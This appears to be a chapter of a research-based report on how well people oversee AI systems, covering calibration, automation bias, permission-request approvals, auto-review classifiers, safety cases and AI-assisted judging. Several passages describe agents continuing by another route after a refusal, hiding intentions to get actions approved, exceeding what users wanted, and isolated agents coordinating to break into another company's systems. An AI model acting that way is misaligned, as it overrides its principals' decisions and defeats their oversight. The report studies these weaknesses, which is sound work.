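| Judge | Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 100% | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Maria | 90% | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| Tom | 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Maria is overconfident. Her average confidence is 96%, but she is right only 80% of the time. Tom's confidence matches his accuracy exactly. Even so, a developer who can recheck 40 verdicts from one of them would do better with Maria. Rechecking the 40 she was less sure about will turn up 17 of her 20 mistakes. Tom's confidence doesn't help identify which of his verdicts are wrong, so rechecking 40 of them at random will turn up about 8 mistakes.

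Researchers measure the two qualities separately. For overconfidence and underconfidence, they group verdicts by stated confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of verdicts in the group × gap between average confidence and share correct)

This is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.16 for Maria and zero for Tom. Discrimination is the ability to tell one's good judgements from one's bad ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding mistakes, and an AUC of 1 means that every correct verdict was given with more confidence than every wrong one. Maria's AUC is 0.78 and Tom's is 0.5.

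A developer can correct for Maria's overconfidence by comparing a sample of her verdicts with known answers and then reading her "90%" as 58%. This wouldn't help with Tom, who gives every verdict the same number. Overconfidence does harm when someone decides whether to recheck at all. If Maria makes that decision, she will expect about 4 mistakes in her 100 verdicts and may not recheck them. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that monitor their own reasoning, warns that researchers may confuse Maria's fault with Tom's.

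### What users think a model knows

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option, but users normally see only the text of the reply. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the model's uncertainty users pick up from that text. Each of 122 participants saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

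In another experiment with 179 people, the explanations began with wording such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The last column of the table covers the cases where this wording matched the model's computed probability.

| Model and measure | Model's own probabilities | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
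| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Users given ordinary explanations trusted the models too much and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Users who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the rest.

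The overconfidence partly reflects the choice of questions, because the researchers chose many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone with a realistic view of the model's overall accuracy would have looked overconfident. This matters much less for PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both sets. The choice of questions also doesn't explain the users' low AUCs, since the models' own probabilities had much higher AUCs on the same questions.

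Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Users' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference that could be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, because raters like detailed explanations and training reproduces what they like. They also mention that once a model has given an answer, it may produce whatever text best fits that answer, which tends to sound confident.

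Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved both measures. The researchers tested this after the fact by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the confidence, and they chose the cut-offs between "sure" and "not sure" that worked best. That probably exaggerates the benefit, but not by much. For GPT-3.5, the AUC averaged over all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.65.

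The better-informed users could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they did not give better answers of their own. Across the exam questions, people who overruled the model were correct 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were correct 39% of the time. Such doubts are still useful if a supervisor can pass the question to an expert.

### Higher scores and the same overestimate

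People also have to judge work they have done with an AI system. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. In the main experiment, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. The researchers promised extra money to anyone who accurately estimated their own score.

People with ChatGPT got 13.3 questions right but thought they had got 17.1. Those without it got 9.7 right but thought they had got 13.6. ChatGPT therefore raised scores by 3.6 points but barely changed how much people overestimated themselves, which was by 3.8 points with it and 3.9 without.

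An earlier experiment by the same team suggested that AI makes people more overconfident. It found about twice as much bias among 246 ChatGPT users as among people who had taken the test without AI in a study by other researchers. The difference disappeared when the team recruited its own comparison group, which makes the later result more convincing.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct, both with ChatGPT (AUC 0.62) and without it (0.61). ChatGPT users rated their confidence at 86 out of 100 for correct answers and 83 for wrong ones. Many had little basis for judging their answers. In the earlier experiment, 59% described relying heavily on ChatGPT, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of about 0.2).

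### Programmers who thought AI was saving them time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a larger error among people who knew their work very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, the programmer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI.

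The programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. After the study, they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting that AI would shorten the tasks by 39% and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

Because there were so few programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers' belief was wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

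The trial measured how long the programmers took, not whether they missed bugs, so it is only indirect evidence about checking. Still, they were supervising the AI closely. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They were also free to work without AI on any task, and Becker and colleagues think over-optimism may have led them to use it too much.

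One likely reason for the mistake is that each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and so couldn't compare the two times. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to confuse with taking less time.

### Results with newer tools

The slowdown was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The ten programmers who returned took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

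The true saving is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. METR (2026) therefore considers the results unreliable and is redesigning the study. Chen and Stratton (2026) provide better evidence in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They analysed work records from 718 companies and found that AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity. With agents, however, reviewing became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and more of the code needed changes.

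Programmers who believe that AI saves them time are therefore more likely to be right now than in early 2025. This doesn't show that they have become better at judging whether it does, because the programmers in the first trial believed the same thing when it was false.

People's estimates of the benefit have also grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked about the value of their work instead, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Seven people reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

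METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that these staff knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their estimates, which would mean that learning about a bias can reduce it. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well.

Measuring the benefit without asking people is difficult too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how much time seven staff had saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and the researcher treats them as a rough upper limit on the real gain. Evaluators saw confidential evidence from inside the company for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but they report that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in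 several ways and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain.

### Feedback and training

People can be well calibrated when they regularly find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters are the usual example, because they give probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained.

The programmers in METR's first trial had similar feedback about how long their tasks took, and they predicted those times fairly well. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Forecasts can correlate well with actual times and still all be too low, so this shows just that the programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. But it suggests that they judged well only where experience had corrected them.

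Their forecasts about AI may also have had some value. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data from the second experiment. AI cut completion time by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. The data are noisy, so this is weak evidence that programmers can tell which tasks suit AI.

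People don't always overestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a test marked out of six. On average, they scored higher than they had predicted, by 0.9 points in the group without AI and 0.5 points in the group with AI and no other intervention. Their confidence was also more informative than in the law-test experiment, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.70 in those two groups.

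Another group in that experiment received feedback meant to make them reflect on their own thinking. The feedback led them to hand less of the work to the AI, but it didn't significantly improve their predictions or their AUC. In this one short study, making people reflect was not enough to make them better calibrated. Telling them after each judgement whether they were right might work better.

Developers could do that for raters by mixing in questions with known answers and showing the result at once. Raters would probably learn how far to trust themselves on questions of that kind. They couldn't get the same practice on tasks where nobody has the answer, which are the tasks scalable oversight is meant for. What they learn may also go out of date when the model changes. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, raters judged 68.7% of programs correctly before the model's RLHF training and 54.3%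 after it. A rater who had learned from feedback to expect 68.7% would have been 14.4 points too confident with the trained model.

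## Do people keep watching once a system is in use?

A rater with ten minutes to judge one answer expects that it may be wrong and has nothing else to do. Someone supervising an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, sees a long series of actions that are nearly all fine, and usually has other work to finish.

Suppose an agent asks a programmer for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose also that reading a request properly takes 30 seconds, while clicking "approve" without reading takes two. Reading every request would take the programmer an extra hour and a half a day and turn up about one harmful request a week. Approving without reading would do no harm 999 times out of 1,000. Weather forecasters learn from daily feedback how far to trust their own judgment, but the programmer would learn from nearly all the feedback that checking is a waste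 of time.

Supervision also requires skill. A programmer who has let an agent write all the code for a year may read every request it makes and still fail to recognise a harmful one.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found the same problem in a flight simulation. People steered and managed the fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system that was meant to deal with engine faults but sometimes missed one. They caught 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability changed from one period to the next, but only 33% when it stayed the same.

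When watching the system was their only task, these people detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They missed faults when other work competed for their attention and the system gave them no reason to check it. Most people who use AI agents are in that position, since they hand over a task so they can do something else.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research that followed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency, or checking an automated system too little, appears when people have several tasks at once. Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't flag and to follow its advice when it is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and automation bias also affects teams. Practice alone does not cure complacency, and neither training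 nor instructions prevent automation bias.

Someone with three tasks and a mostly reliable machine has good reason to look elsewhere most of the time, so the word "complacency" makes a reasonable choice sound like a character flaw. The 1993 experiment suggests one remedy, which is to give the person watching nothing else to do. A nuclear plant can do that, but it probably isn't practical for a programmer who bought a coding agent to save time.

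### How people respond to an agent's requests

By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in March. But Anthropic found that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Plans may be wrong more often than commands. People also probably read a plan, which is a single document about something they care about, but skim the hundredth command of the day.

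To find out how closely people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

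The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers protecting their own data might do better. The fall from 17% to 5% may also have happened partly because the testers who got through 50 requests in a session were hasty from the start. Still, the command was obviously dangerous, and subtler ones would presumably get through more often.

Many users no longer read permission requests because they have set their tools not to send them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the tool's command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI staff, a sizable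 minority of whom allowed every command beginning with "python".

People review agents' actions poorly partly because the requests for approval don't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in that script. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't help, because it shows the command but not what it will do to the files.

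Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports an interview with a software practitioner who turned down several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. The study also suggests that people may keep approving requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

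### What changes with experience

Experienced users more often let an AI agent act without asking, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. New users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong.

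The Decoder gave a less generous reading of the study, noting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The figures fit either reading, because nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. An interruption rate of 9% may be plenty if users are watching closely, but users who have switched to another window will interrupt only when they happen to look back.

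*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, proposes two hypotheses for later research: people who watch an agent's output and interrupt it read its permission requests less closely, and people read these requests less closely as they pile up. Anthropic's experiment gives the second hypothesis some support.

### Programs that approve in place of people

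AI companies have responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. The classifier in auto mode, Claude Code's new default, blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

The classifier receives only the user's requests and the actions Claude attempts, not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to get an action approved. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

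The classifier's results on real cases are weaker. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an early version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

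Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode themselves. Cautious people may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

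OpenAI has built something similar. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and needs permission to do anything outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI, 720 needed permission. A second agent approved 713 of these and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have faced all 720 requests.

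A person can easily read three requests, and each is much more likely to matter. But no person reads the other 717, so the person now depends on the reviewing agent. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled it into approving some commands. The agent also doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox.

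Both companies profit when agents run longer without stopping, and so does Cursor, another maker of coding tools, where Gomes and McPeak make the same case for automatic review. All three therefore have an interest in finding that people are poor reviewers. But Anthropic's result is so lopsided that a moderate bias in the test wouldn't reverse it. Anthropic's advice is also more cautious than its marketing, since the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, although they will have had much less practice by then.

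Some proposals would make close watching less necessary. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal before they start, show what an action will do, and keep checkpoints so that users can undo mistakes. Users could also set rules in advance, in plain language, about which consequences they will accept. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests this with people without a professional software background, but cites an earlier analysis that found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation. For example, a rule that lets an agent delete temporary files may be sensible at first, but becomes a problem if someone later saves important work in the temporary folder.

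### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight.

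Some researchers argue that people become less able to supervise an agent as they use it. The user has to get the work done and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent usually succeeds, the user becomes a spectator and loses track of what the agent is doing. The user also does less of the underlying work, and gradually loses the knowledge needed to find a mistake.

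Training could make this worse if developers treat approvals as a sign of success. A tired user who approves a confident summary would then be teaching the next model to write confident summaries. Models might learn to produce plans that are easy to skim, and users would scrutinise them even less. OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o came about in much this way, although fatigue probably had little to do with it.

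The evidence is better for failing attention, which Anthropic's testers showed within a single session, than for the loss of skill. On skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely mostly on research into other kinds of automation, on programmers' own accounts, and on early evidence such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent. In their slogan, they also blame oversight for a loss of skill that delegation probably causes. A programmer who reviewed an agent's code in the morning and wrote code unaided in the afternoon might stay quite skilled.

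Their remedies include that kind of unaided practice, breaks, rotation between tasks, and having someone who doesn't benefit from the work approve it. An overseer might have to write down an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could also plant known errors in the agent's output and give overseers who miss them a rest or more training.

Planted errors also help by making faults less rare. In the earlier example, a programmer who read every request would find one harmful request a week. If the employer planted one in every 100 requests, the programmer would find two a day and have a reason to keep reading. But someone has to design the planted errors, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse. They also recommend teaching people to notice when their attention is flagging, which looks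 less promising because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training doesn't prevent automation bias.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with a second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that reading an explanation takes attention that users are already running out of, that explanations can be wrong, and that no interface can make up for a job that leaves someone exhausted.

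The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are better aligned with what people want. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this yet, and that training on human preferences can't solve the problem if the raters have stopped paying attention. They also think some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs.

Anthropic's experiment raises an objection not quite covered by the other three, that a program may already review routine commands much better than the people it replaces. Mitchell and colleagues allow automated checks, but only on matters that need no judgement. Deciding whether a command goes beyond what the user wanted does need judgement, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes there.

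### How developers watch their own systems

AI companies have specialists and more computing power than any user, but they also rely on people noticing problems. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the assessment by six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on it for three months.

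Part of DeepMind's argument was roughly that normal oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company. To do severe harm, an AI system under comparable oversight would therefore need to be as good at hiding its actions as the most skilled people. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm because tests showed it was not that good. The level of skill the tests check for thus depends on the claim about oversight. If ordinary oversight is weaker than DeepMind assumed, a much less skilled system could get past it.

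Barrett and colleagues found no case studies, worked examples or data behind that claim, and called it an "intuitive analogy". They offered two counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In both cases, ordinary controls let a single bad change through without anyone having to hide it. Knight's loss was below the $1 billion the reviewers used to define severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

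They also doubted the comparison with employees. AI systems work faster, can make the same mistake in many places at once, and may produce more than people can review. Reviewers get tired, run short of time and trust the systems too much. DeepMind itself had mentioned some related weaknesses, but did not explain what its oversight consisted of in practice.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, so the company may have had better evidence than it published. They were also unsure whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

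The first subject of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists among the report's topics a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored.

METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result from such monitoring is therefore weaker evidence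 of safety than it seems, and will become weaker as the models improve.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes three ways of overseeing agents. People can steer an agent by setting its task and permissions before it starts, monitor it while it works, or audit what it did afterwards. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how steering and monitoring can fail together. During a security test, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other, and hundreds of them joined in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Whatever monitoring was in place did not stop them in time. METR's account of how the agents had coordinated appeared in August, but an audit of that kind can prevent only future break-ins.

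The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that monitoring is also becoming more difficult, partly because leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave behind. Overseers must be able to understand a system's output, watch for anomalies, and override or disregard its recommendations. They must also stay alert to automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

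Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies require. Research on people who work with algorithms suggests that they can't reliably tell good advice from bad. Requiring their oversight may therefore do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets the organisations behind it shift the blame to the people overseeing it. Green thinks an institution should have to show that its proposed oversight works before it uses the system.

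If instructions don't prevent automation bias, Article 14's legal instruction to watch out for it probably won't either. But Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the systems, so a regulator could insist on evidence that they can.

Human oversight can support human dignity, legitimacy and accountability as well as catch errors, as Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) mention in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*. A patient who loses a treatment on a computer's advice may want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person is no better at medicine than the computer. But oversight serves these other purposes only if the overseer had a real chance to decide otherwise. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an "illusion of human control" in which people have the responsibility but not the power to prevent harm.

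Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight can fail easily and that in some situations it may not be humanly possible. They therefore treat it as something an organisation designs and tests. The organisation has to assign named people to the job, train them, and give them time and the means to intervene. They also divide the work between people who see different things. In their example of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer checks accuracy across many scans for a slow decline that the radiologist may be too busy to notice, and a compliance officer can demand that the developer retrain the program.

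One way to judge oversight is by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. A hospital where radiologists work alongside a program that looks for bleeds on scans could at least partly measure this. It could slip scans with known bleeds that the program had missed into the radiologists' normal work and count how many they caught. If they caught only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the hospital would know not to rely on them as its safeguard.

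## Does help from AI make human judges more reliable?

People checking an AI system's work might catch more faults with help from AI. The first tests of this idea were promising, but later ones found that the help can also lead people to make mistakes they would have avoided alone.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often got such questions wrong. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which people had only five minutes to consult. The table shows the share of correct answers.

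| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best, and much higher than people working alone. They worked out ways to test what it told them. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text. For the exam questions, they asked it whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time, and watched for inconsistencies.

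The experiment reported results from only four people on each task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had done extremely well without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which let people learn which strategies worked. That isn't possible on tasks without an answer key. On the exam questions, the model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. When the group's combined vote carried 99% confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

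In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that more questioning was not associated with better answers. On the exam questions, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. People may have talked longer about harder questions, but the researchers suggest that many used a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

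Some rough arithmetic shows how well that strategy could work. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the others. Alone, they would score

43% + 57% × 0.25 = 57%

If they copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they would score

43% + 57% × 0.57 = 75%

These are almost exactly the scores that Bowman and colleagues observed, yet nobody in this example evaluated any of the model's answers. The match shows that the gain could have come from what people already knew, though it doesn't prove that they behaved this way. People who follow this strategy accept every mistake the model makes on questions they can't answer themselves. As models improve, there will also be fewer questions that people can answer and the model can't.

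The story questions are better evidence that people were really checking. Recchia and colleagues found no link on these questions between the length of a conversation and its success, and nobody could have known the answers in advance. A person in a hurry can also verify a quotation.

### What people do with an adviser's answer

Trials of debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, have had mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text the judges could not see, and the judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges who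 could not see the text. But Kenton and colleagues found that when judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the mistakes people made with a single adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser has a strong incentive to point out that evidence. This finding matters for ordinary use of AI because someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is also listening to a single adviser.

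However, the advisers in these trials had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed such an adviser would score only 50%, which is a low baseline for debate to beat. A real assistant normally gives its best answer. If it is right 75% of the time, people can score 75% by copying it, so a method of oversight is useful only if it helps them score higher than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges overseeing a leading model had done better than they would have by copying its answers.

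Two experiments used this tougher comparison. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people who talked to it were right only 69% of the time. Another group also read a short argument for each option and scored 73%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each option was to be right, then saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates. They knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave their final estimates. Half of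 them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its answer.

After roughly 16 hours of research each, freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done just as well by accepting those answers without doing any research.

The research made people more confident in the model's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that the only possible conclusion was "that AI was correct". Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what they already believe.

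Finding no contradiction is a reason to become slightly more confident. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the search turns up nothing, the chance that the answer is right rises to 80%. If it does turn up a contradiction, the chance falls to 33%. For wrong answers, the average after the search is

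0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 33% = 66%

which is lower than the original 75%. People who weigh evidence correctly may therefore become more sure of some wrong answers, but on average they should become less sure. The freelancers moved in the opposite direction. GPT-4 got only 12 of the questions wrong, though, and those may have been ones where the evidence online was unusually misleading.

Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions for those 12 questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better suggestions might have helped, and so might a full debate, which the researchers did not test. But the result fits a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which Recchia and colleagues cite. In those experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the people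 alone when they were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

### Losing the corrections that people could have made

A human judge who is less accurate than a model can still be useful if the two get different questions wrong. Researchers call this complementarity. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the largest test of it on tasks related to AI safety, using 3,957 items from eight datasets. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction.

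The 416 raters made 35,613 judgements. Three people judged each item without help, three with one form of AI help and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer. Without help, the human answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows how often each was right on the same items.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
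|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The researchers call the 12.7% of items where people were right and the model was wrong the opportunity. The 15.5% where the model was right and people were wrong is the risk, because trusting people there would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right whenever either was right:

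65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or 21.7%. The actual figure is smaller because some items were hard for both. But the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash overlapped more with each other than either model's errors did with people's. People were especially good at spotting danger. Among household tasks with clearly specified actions, they correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused two that people accepted.

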